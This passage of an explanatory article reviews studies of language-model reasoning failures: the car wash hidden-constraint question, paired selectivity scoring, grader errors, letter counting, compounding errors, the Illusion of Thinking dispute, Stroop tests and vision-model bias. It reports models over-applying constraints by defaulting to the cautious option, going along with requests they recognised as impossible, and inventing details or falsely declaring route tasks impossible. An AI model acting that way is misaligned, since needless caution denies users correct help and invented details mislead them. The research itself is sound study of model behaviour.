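| Scope | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9 |
| Capability | A person can't carry a sofa on foot | 91.0 |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre can't be driven | 93.3 |

Overall, the models got 84.2% of the 142 prompts right, so they handle most hidden constraints. Presence constraints were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4% on them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.0%, GPT-5.4 60.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.1%.

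For 19 scenarios, the researchers also varied the strength of the cue. In one scenario, the three versions put the car wash "literally 50 meters from my front door", a ten-minute walk away, and about two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% and then 84.3% as the cue weakened. This agrees with the distance sweep, but the models may not have noticed the constraint more often. Most people would drive two miles for any errand, so a model can get the last version right without considering that the car has to be at the car wash.

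Another 141 prompts removed the constraint, for instance by changing the errand to picking up a gift card at the car wash counter, so that walking became the right answer. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on these than on the prompts with a constraint. These models may default to the cautious option, but the rewriting had changed a lot besides the constraint. In 100 pairs that the researchers checked, the two versions differed in length by ten words on average.

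### Scoring questions in pairs

Li and colleagues therefore built 100 minimal pairs. The two versions in each pair differ in length by at most two words. In one pair, only a single word changes, from "couch" to "lamp". A person can carry the lamp but not the couch, so the right choice changes too.

The pairs came from 141 candidates drafted with a language model's help. Five people rated each version of a scenario, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario. A pair qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in each version and two other people agreed that nothing else had changed. In July 2026, ten models answered each version seven times by choosing between two options.

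Call the action that respects the constraint, such as driving, the cautious one. Let p_A be how often a model chooses it when the constraint applies, and p_R how often it chooses it when the constraint has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R

A model that always acts on the constraint when it applies, and never otherwise, has a selectivity of 1. A model that always says "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity is 0, even though it gets every ordinary car wash question right. To put selectivity on the same scale as accuracy, the researchers average the model's scores on the two versions:

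paired score = ½[p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S)/2

Ordinary tests contain only questions where the constraint applies, so they report p_A. Subtracting the paired score from it gives

p_A − ½(1 + p_A − p_R) = ½(p_A + p_R − 1) = ½[p_R − (1 − p_A)]

Here p_R is the rate at which a model over-applies constraints, and 1 − p_A is the rate at which it misses them. If a model over-applies constraints more often than it misses them, ordinary accuracy therefore overstates its paired score by half the difference between the two rates.

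GPT-5.4 chose the cautious action 92% of the time when the constraint applied and 31% of the time when it didn't. Its selectivity is therefore 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its paired score is about 0.81, well below its ordinary accuracy of 0.92. Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the cautious action when the constraint applied, but also chose it 18% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity is 0.82 and its paired score is 0.91, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 1.00. The human raters' rates were 96% and 10%, which give a selectivity of 0.86 and a paired score of 0.93. Some figures in the table differ slightly because it uses unrounded rates.

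| | Cautious action when the constraint applies (p_A) | Cautious action when it doesn't (p_R) | Selectivity (S) | Paired score | Overstatement by ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 0.055 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 0.080 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 0.092 |
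| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 | 0.090 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 | 0.075 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 | 0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 0.111 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 0.099 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 | 0.032 |

All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them, much as models answer riddles as if they contained tricks even when they don't. When models are ranked by paired score instead of ordinary accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 falls from first to fourth and DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second.

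DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly more selective than the human raters, but the 95% confidence interval for its selectivity, 0.82 to 0.92, is too wide to separate the two. The human figure is also optimistic, because the same ratings determined which pairs were included. A pair was excluded if two of the five raters disagreed with the rest. This rule alone guarantees that the raters' selectivity on the remaining pairs is at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A fair baseline would need people who had no part in choosing the questions.

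Over-application is arguably less harmful than missing a constraint, since needlessly driving a lamp across town wastes a little petrol, while arriving at the car wash on foot wastes the trip. Selectivity counts both errors equally, although a cautious default could be sensible for a model that is unsure what the user needs. Raters also found the versions without a constraint less natural, scoring them between 3.3 and 3.6 out of 5, compared with 4.0 to 4.2 for the versions with one. An odd question may make a model more cautious.

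Models over-applied all five kinds of constraint at similar rates, between 19% and 28%. The constraints they missed were mostly about presence. When a presence constraint applied, the models acted on it 73% of the time, compared with 92% to almost 100% for the other kinds. On average, they said to drive only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

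IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky said that the original car wash question no longer fools models because it has "been learned". If so, many of them didn't apply the lesson to similar questions about a tyre shop. GPT-5.4 chose the right action in 47% of its answers to the questions on presence, and Llama 4 Scout in 28%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every one of these questions right on every attempt, so Li and colleagues go too far when they write that frontier models haven't solved the car wash problem. There were only 16 questions, so the result doesn't prove that either model is flawless, but it is much better than the general failure in February.

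The researchers also added a clause stating the constraint, such as that the couch is too heavy to carry. Models that often missed constraints mostly acted on them when they were stated. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy was 16 percentage points higher with this kind of clause than with an irrelevant clause of the same length about the couch's fabric.

### When the grader knows the constraint

Many researchers use a language model to grade answers and give it notes on what each question tests. Li and colleagues found that these notes can cause serious grading errors when questions come in pairs, one with a hidden constraint and one with that constraint removed. They had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers twice. One set of instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply. The other also described the hidden constraint, even for questions that no longer had it.

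With the plain instructions, the grader made no mistakes. With the extra description, it still correctly graded all 360 answers in cases where the constraint applied. In the other 120 cases, where it didn't apply, the grader marked 95 of the 96 correct answers as wrong. It graded them as if the constraint applied, even though the instructions gave it the correct answer. A researcher who trusted those grades would conclude that models almost always apply the constraint when they shouldn't.

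The grader for the 500 prompts had more information, because its notes marked when a constraint had been removed. Even so, two people who regraded a sample agreed with it less often on prompts with a constraint removed (75% and 87%) than on the rest (89% to 97%). The minimal pairs avoided this problem because a simple program read off which option the model had chosen.

### Can a better prompt fix it?

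Jo, an independent researcher, became interested in the car wash question when an interview-coaching app answered it correctly and other systems didn't. To find out which part of the app's prompt was responsible, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with each of six prompts. In this version of the question, the car wash was 100 metres away.

| Prompt | Answers that said to drive (of 20) |
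|---|---|
| The question alone | 0 |
| Told to act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and her parked car | 6 |
| Adviser, plus the STAR method | 17 |
| Adviser, STAR and the facts | 19 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 |

STAR (situation, task, action, result) is a common way to structure answers in job interviews. Telling the model to use it raised the score from 0% to 85%. Telling the model that the user had a Honda Civic parked in her driveway gave it every fact it needed, but raised the score only to 30%. The difference between these two prompts is too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.001). The increase from 17 to 20 correct answers could be due to chance, so there is little reason to think that the final additions mattered.

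Jo traces the improvement to the second step, where the model has to write down the task. The task was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and about getting the person there in the 3 wrong ones. Once the model has written a task statement about the car, "drive" is a natural continuation. This also suggests why presence is the hardest kind of constraint. "Should I walk or drive?" sounds like a question about how a person should travel, and the car appears only as one of two ways to make the trip.

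The improvement did not carry over to a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in 20 out of 20 tries with the ten-line STAR prompt, and then in another 100 out of 100. When the same instruction was placed inside the coaching app's prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines, the model was right in 0 out of 20 tries with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another.

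According to Jo, other lines in the long prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", made the model give its answer before it reasoned. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. That example fits the explanation well, but the long prompt differed in other ways. It instructed the model to play a candidate in a job interview and to answer most questions in 30 to 60 words. The follow-up also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 on the bare question, so it can't show how much of the perfect score was due to STAR.

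Both of Jo's studies used a single question whose answer was always "drive", so a prompt that simply made a model favour driving would have done just as well. Li and colleagues checked for this by trying three prompts on their minimal pairs. One asked the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions that the goal requires, and the third to break the goal into steps or resources. They tried each prompt on four models, for twelve comparisons in total.

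Eleven of the twelve estimates showed no reliable gain in selectivity, and six were negative. The exception was DeepSeek R1, whose selectivity rose by 0.04 when it broke down the goal. Listing the conditions made GPT-5.4 over-apply constraints about 5 percentage points more often and hardly changed how often it missed them. A fourth prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the main object or place was unavailable, raised DeepSeek R1's over-application by 31 points and cut its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53.

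Most of the models already noticed nearly all the constraints, so the prompts might have had little room to help. GPT-5.4 did have room to improve, since all the constraints it missed were about presence, where it was right 47% of the time. Each of the three prompts raised its accuracy across the 100 questions by 0.4 points, which works out to 2.5 points on the 16 about presence, far less than Jo's jump of 85 points.

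The test's answer format may have made the prompts less effective. Models had to put their choice on the first line of the reply, so unless they reasoned before replying, they had to choose before listing the conditions. According to Jo's follow-up, that order stops structured reasoning from working. The twelve comparisons are good evidence that adding a line to a prompt isn't a general fix, but weaker evidence about how models do when they can work through the task before choosing.

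The prompt that asks for a list of conditions had seemed to help on the earlier 500 prompts, raising the share that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten tries from 65.8% to 74.8%. Li and colleagues present this as an improvement that disappears under paired scoring. Their point is convincing for Llama 4 Scout, whose overall score rose while its score on questions with a constraint fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. But GPT-5.4 improved by more than ten points both on questions with a constraint and on those without, which a shift towards caution alone wouldn't produce. The two tests also differ in format and grading, and the researchers accept that they can't say which difference matters.

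### Do the models know that the car has to be there?

Models probably know that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the bare question wrongly and Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. Jo's follow-up hints strongly at the mistake, but it doesn't state that the car has to be there.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, propose that models have a "salience bias", in which prominent details such as numbers lead them to start calculating before they check whether the plan can work. To test this, they wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but full of figures that could prompt a model to start planning. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres underwater, and buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's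 rain. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't go along with the request.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%, and eight of the twelve models scored below 30%. These scores are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers repeatedly rewrote the requests and kept those that a strong reasoning model failed. Models did worse as the number of irrelevant figures increased, which fits the finding that a stronger cue makes a hidden constraint easier to miss.

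Models also often noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. Wu, Xue and colleagues report that GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, complied 86.2% of the time even after recognising the problem, but that figure excludes requests it recognised as impossible and properly refused. With those included, GLM-5.1 went ahead in about 62% of the cases where it had recognised the problem, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 20%.

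Agreeableness may explain why a model helps someone who asks for help with an impossible plan. The car wash error is slightly different, because the question offers a perfectly good answer and choosing the other one doesn't make the model any more agreeable.

The researchers conclude that the bias arises because models fail to use knowledge they have. They took cases in which four models had noticed the trap but complied anyway, and asked about the same fact without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the answers were correct. But the models had already shown this knowledge by mentioning the fact. The experiment left out the more important cases, in which a model never raised the problem. These made up between 29% and 60% of answers.

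*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) draws a similar distinction and adds that a model can answer correctly without using the constraint if it favours the cautious option by default. Minimal pairs can reveal this default in a model's answers. To find it inside the network, researchers have to alter the internal signal for the constraint and see whether the decision changes.

Wu, Xue and colleagues also tested three ways of prompting models to check whether a request was feasible, and all three raised the scores considerably. The simplest, an open-ended instruction to check feasibility first, worked better than one that required a formal verdict. But every request in the test was impossible, so a prompt that made a model object to everything would also have raised its score.

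## Why do models miscount letters, words and objects?

Counting errors can begin with the input, because text and pictures reach a model in units that don't match the things it has to count. A long count also gives the model many chances to make a mistake, and a familiar picture can lead it to report what is usually there instead of what the picture shows.

### Letters inside tokens

Many models use tokens produced by byte-pair encoding. Before training the model, developers run a program over a large sample of text. The program starts with small units such as single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units, joins them into a new unit, and repeats this many thousands of times. Frequent words end up as single tokens and rarer ones as several pieces. This lets a model handle new words, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out that no fixed list of whole words could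 cover these.

GPT-4o's software splits "strawberry" into the tokens "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024). One r is in "raw" and two are in "berry". To count the r's, a model that receives only tokens must have learned how each token is spelled, which ordinary text seldom states.

If a model first spells out "strawberry" as "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", most letters become separate tokens, and it can find an r in the third, eighth and ninth places. The separator matters, though, because it often merges with the letter beside it into a single new token, as *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) notes. That paper had GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet count letters in strings such as mixtures of a and b.

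Malek and colleagues tested how well models count a word compared with a letter in Wikipedia passages. They used 20 passages per setting and gave each model five attempts per passage. The table shows how many passages each model got right at least once.

| Model | One word, at least 50 words of text (%) | One word, at least 150 words (%) | One letter, at least 50 words (%) | One letter, at least 150 words (%) |
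|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 15 | 15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 80 | 30 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95 | 90 | 15 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 95 | 90 | 15 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95 | 65 | 10 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 90 | 5 | 0 |

The gap between counting letters and counting words is probably due partly to tokenisation, as Malek and colleagues argue, but letter counts also tend to be larger. A common letter can appear dozens of times in a hundred words of English, while most words appear only once or a few times. *CharBench* (2025), a set of letter-level questions on which models averaged 50.3%, found that counting accuracy depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the tokeniser split the word.

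The results for o1 also show that a model can count letters even though it receives text as tokens. A reasoning mode didn't guarantee success, since DeepSeek-R1 has one and did worst of all.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, the steps are independent, and an error at any step spoils the result. The chance of getting all n steps right is then pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, this is about 0.37, so a model that is 99% accurate at each step will fail nearly two times in three.

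Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to ask how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to some level s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy this rises to about 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,930. Models with these three accuracies would score almost the same on a test made of single steps.

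To measure the effect, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached. They then named one word per turn, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. If "apple" is worth 12 and "house" is worth −40, the right replies are 12 and then −28. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

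At a steady accuracy of 99%, the models would have lasted 69 turns, so they must have become less accurate as they went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier replies in the conversation. Even when all of those replies were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length itself reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors, apparently because models without a reasoning mode continued the pattern of mistakes. Larger models lasted longer but were no less prone to this. The planted errors didn't affect models with a reasoning mode.

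### Longer formulas, stories and journeys

Malek and colleagues built other tasks whose size they could increase at will. In one, a model receives a logical formula, such as "(P and not Q) or R", and four ways of making its parts true or false, and has to find the one that makes the whole formula true. The word problems describe people exchanging apples, with extra people and sentences that have no bearing on the answer. The travel task asks for a route that visits enough cities within a budget. These are 2025 results for models that companies have since replaced:

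| Task and size | o1 (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with up to 4 levels | 100 | 100 | 75 | 98 |
| Formula with up to 12 levels | 35 | 35 | 17 | 35 |
| Word problem, 1 irrelevant person | 50 | 75 | 58 | 50 |
| Word problem, 6 irrelevant people and 60 irrelevant sentences | 30 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Route through 5 of 10 cities | 100 | 90 | 34 | 70 |
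| Route through 8 of 20 cities | 75 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

On the largest formulas, the models did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Scoring was more lenient on the other two tasks, where a problem again counted as solved if one of five attempts succeeded.

Accumulating errors explain only some of these failures. On the travel problems, models often tried a few routes and declared the task impossible, or met the budget by inventing details. On long formulas, they looked for a quick way to rule out options. These are all shortcuts to avoid working through the problem, and they stop working as the problem grows.

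These tasks are less clearly easy for people than counting words is. Each extra level can double the size of a formula, and finding a cheap route through eight cities requires a search. When the word problems included just one irrelevant person, o1 solved only half of them, even with five attempts.

DeepSeek-R1's scores for picking the correct negation of a formula look wrong. It scored 15% on the smallest formulas, which is worse than guessing, and between 68% and 82% on the largest. A model that can handle large formulas shouldn't fail on small ones, so the low score may be due to the format of its answers or the marking.

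### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, made the effect of length famous in June 2025. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

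Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini all did well on puzzles up to a certain size, and then their accuracy fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models don't develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

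Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen began the reply as a joke and credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, but one of its objections was decisive. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. If the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the study included such cases and counted them as failures by the models.

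Lawsen also argued that models stop early because the full answer is too long. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But at about ten tokens per move, the solution for eight disks takes some 2,550 tokens, and the models could write up to 64,000. The solution would exceed that limit only from 13 disks, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before that.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river crossings with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. They attribute the change to the river crossings to a shift in the puzzle's structure, but the obvious reason is that those cases can't be solved. Their answer on output length is stronger. With eight disks, the first illegal or mistaken move typically came around move 40 of 255, whereas a model that had only cut its answer short would have listed correct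 moves up to the point where it stopped.

A steady rate of random slips doesn't fit these results either. A model that made one error in every 40 moves would solve the 31-move, five-disk puzzle about 46% of the time (0.975³¹ ≈ 0.46), but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. The error rate per move must have risen with the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10. Random token sampling also wasn't the main cause. With the temperature at zero, DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks, where it had succeeded 18.2% of the time with normal settings.

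Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the river-crossing and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each case ten times. When they used only river crossings that have a solution, the model reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat that held four. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of moves work. On the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks.

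The findings about the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi and the failures on small river crossings with few possible solutions therefore still stand despite the criticism, but the claim about large river crossings doesn't. It is also hard to infer a general limit on reasoning from a study that didn't test people, many of whom would surely make a mistake writing out 255 moves.

Later in 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got small models without a reasoning mode through a Tower of Hanoi of more than a million moves. They made each move a separate request containing only what that move required, and discarded replies with signs of trouble, such as a faulty format. They then repeated the request until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the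 right one wins with probability

pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ]

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 moves. That gives roughly a 34% chance of completing the 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks without an error. A lead of four votes raises the chance to 99%. The researchers had decided beforehand how to divide the task, so the result shows that models can carry out a very long procedure with outside help, but it does not show whether they could organise one.

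### Naming colours in ever longer lists

Longer inputs can also make a model stop following an instruction. In the Stroop task, a standard test of attention from the 1930s, people name the ink color of a word, so if "blue" is printed in red, the right response is "red". People are slower when the word and the ink color don't match, because reading is automatic. In a version for language models, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images of up to 40 words.

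| Words in the list, all in mismatched ink | GPT-4o (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91 | Not reported |
| 10 | 57 | Not reported |
| 20 | 22 | 76 |
| 40 | 15 | 24 |

These figures come from PNAS Nexus' press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, and from TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, which puts human accuracy at around 95% even in sessions of up to an hour. In lists that mixed matching and mismatched words, the models named almost none of the mismatched colours correctly. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives scores of 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude at 40 words, possibly for those mixed lists.

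Each score is the share of individual words whose colour was named correctly, so the risk of error compounding over a longer list can't explain why scores fall. If that risk were fixed for each word, a list of 40 would score the same as a list of 5. The models must have become more likely to misname each colour as the list grew. Their accuracy was nearly perfect on long lists of coloured rows of X's, so they could find and name the colours. They went back to reading only when the items were colour words.

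Patel and colleagues attribute this to the design of transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. They think transformers lack anything like the human ability to keep following a goal when it conflicts with a habit, and the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* calls the models "fundamentally limited". This explanation remains a hypothesis because the experiment compared models' answers without varying their design. Patel told Dolan that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists reliably, though he would consider that a task-specific skill.

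*CogBattery* (2026) is one of two other studies that make a fixed limit less likely. It used a text-only Stroop task. When word and colour disagreed, models gave the word instead of the colour in 37.6% of trials, compared with 4.2% for people. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the excess over people was only about 9 percentage points, and it appeared in four of them.

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) gave six models pictures of colour words and asked, "What color is the word in this image?" The models named the ink colour in 24% to 97% of answers. The question was deliberately ambiguous, so some low scores may reflect a different reading of it. Unexpectedly, one model, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, scored only 31.1% when told to ignore the written word, but 60.0% with another prompt.

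### Extra legs and absent illusions

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts pictures. In a common design, a network called a vision encoder divides the picture into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers. A layer then converts these lists into the form the language model uses for text tokens, and the language model processes them together with the question. A square may contain parts of two objects or no object at all, so the language model doesn't receive a list of objects to count.

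*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these models count what is in a picture or repeat what they learned in training. The researchers changed one detail in pictures of familiar subjects and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The five models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly.

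| Subject | Change | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1 |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3 |
| Logos of car and shoe brands | A stripe, circle or other element changed | 6.1 |
| Flags | A star or stripe added or removed | 9.3 |
| Grids of dots or tally marks | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4 |
| Chess sets | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3 |
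| Optical illusions | Half the pictures altered to reverse the answer | 50.9 |

The models' average accuracy was 17.05%, or about 11% without the illusions, which are yes-or-no questions that guessing would get right half the time. In about three-quarters of cases, the models gave the answer that would have been right for the usual version, such as three stripes for an Adidas logo that had four.

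Poor visual perception explains some of the errors. The models' accuracy was lower on car logos (0.4%), which are often tiny in the photograph, than on shoe logos (17.6%). But the information about legs seems to have reached the models. When Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers produced by the vision encoders, it was 95% accurate on the leg-counting pictures. This suggests that the count goes wrong in the language model, though the classifier might have picked up traces of the editing instead of the extra leg.

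Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and halved the share of stock answers, as one would expect if the surroundings prompt the model to recall the familiar subject. Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. But memory of famous objects can't fully explain the errors, because the grids were new and more than half of the wrong answers about them matched the pattern of the surrounding cells.

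Vo and colleagues' optical illusion tests are a larger version of Ullman's experiment, in which models reported an illusion in pictures that contained none. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. Vo and colleagues also drew versions in which the two circles really did differ in size. The models were right about only 23.7% of such altered pictures. Their overall average was 50.9%, so they must have been right about roughly 78% of the originals. They therefore gave the textbook answer almost as often when it was false (76%) as when it was true (about 78%).

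People don't find all of this trivial. Under a time limit, they scored between about 45% and 96%. The newest models that Vo and colleagues tested, GPT-5 and Grok 4, did about as badly as the others. Both date from 2025, so models from late 2026 may score differently. Pictures still cause errors in 2026 models, as the neon sign in *Humanity's First Exam* shows.

### What written reasoning and code can fix

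Letter counting is the easiest of these problems to fix. Instead of answering at once, a model can spell the word out in its reasoning or write one line of code that counts the letter exactly.

Written reasoning also lets models complete longer tasks, though there is still a limit. Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up the values of many words and add them in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. A model with an even chance of completing 2,100 steps correctly makes about one error every 3,000 steps.

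Writing code removes the limit when a short program can carry out the steps. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and nearly all their answers were correct, though the trials were few. The program is a standard exercise, so a model may have memorised it. Shojaee and colleagues object that using a tool doesn't show whether a model can follow the steps itself. This objection matters for judging how models reason, but much less to someone who needs the right list of moves.

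Some of the newer models in the Stroop study also ran code, and Patel says they then tended to solve the task perfectly. He regards this as avoiding the test, like a person blurring their vision. The code works because it can read the ink colour directly from the pixels. No comparably simple program can find a dog's legs in a photograph.

Reasoning and tools therefore helped much less on the altered pictures. On some of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined. Models may write more about harder pictures, so the decline doesn't prove that extra reasoning did harm. Access to code and image tools, for example to crop or enlarge part of a picture, raised o4-mini's counting accuracy only from 23.2% to 25.1%. The model used them for just 30% of the questions, and did better when it spent longer on them. Models trained specifically to count, such as Molmo-72B,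 averaged 36%.

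## How does training produce these errors?

A model that reports three stripes on a four-striped Adidas logo gives the answer that is almost always right in its training data. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, argue that such errors are predictable from how models are trained. Models are trained mostly to predict the next word of ordinary text, so they should do better when the task, the input or the answer is common in text, even if the same procedure gives the correct answer in common and rare cases.

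### Decoding one word by hand

Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet and goes back to a after z. A shift of 13 is called rot-13, and people use it on internet forums to hide spoilers. To decode "bjy", count back 13 places from each letter:

- b is the 2nd letter. Counting back past a and round to z gives the 15th, o.
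- j is the 10th letter, which gives the 23rd, w.
- y is the 25th letter, which gives the 12th, l.

The word is "owl". With a shift of 12, it would be encoded as "aix", and you would decode it by counting back 12 places instead. The method is the same for any word and any shift.

When GPT-4 decoded a rot-13 sentence that ended "a bridge of their owl", it wrote "a bridge of their own". Researchers had made each test sentence by changing one word of an ordinary sentence to a similar but unlikely one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both restored the likely original more often than they decoded the altered sentence correctly.

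Bayes' rule shows why this might happen. For an encoded message m and a possible decoding d,

P(d | m) ∝ P(m | d) × P(d)

P(m | d) measures how well the decoding fits the message, and P(d) is how likely the sentence is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, P(m | d) is zero for every sentence except the right one, so P(d) can't affect the answer. But a model learns the cipher imperfectly. Suppose it gives "owl" a fit of 0.95 and "own" a fit of 0.01, while "own" is 1,000 times as likely to end the sentence. Multiplying the two factors then makes "own" about ten times as probable as "owl".

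McCoy and colleagues use this calculation to predict where errors will occur, but don't claim that models carry it out. If a task is rare in the training data, the model's estimate of the fit will be poor, and P(d) will have more influence. The input's probability should matter less, because models can often apply what they have learned to new inputs. In the experiments, the input's probability made a large difference mainly when models had to recall the birthdays of public figures, which nobody can work out from a name.

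### Likely answers and common tasks

McCoy and colleagues tested five models on eleven tasks. For the cipher task, they used 100 sentences from a news site, a second set in which they replaced some words with unlikely ones, and a third in which they also shuffled the words. They report that GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When it had to put reversed sentences back in order, it scored 97% when the correct answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% when it was a jumble of words.

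The longer preprint, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), gives GPT-4's scores on pairs of tasks that need the same kind of procedure:

| Common task | Score (%) | Rare task | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 1 | 82 | Decode a shift of 2 | 2 |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76 | Join the second letters | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0 |

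GPT-4 decoded at least half of the shift-cipher messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but fewer than 3% with any other shift. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the three most common in C4, a large public collection of web text. Tokenisation is unlikely to explain the pattern, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of a set of single-token words correctly.

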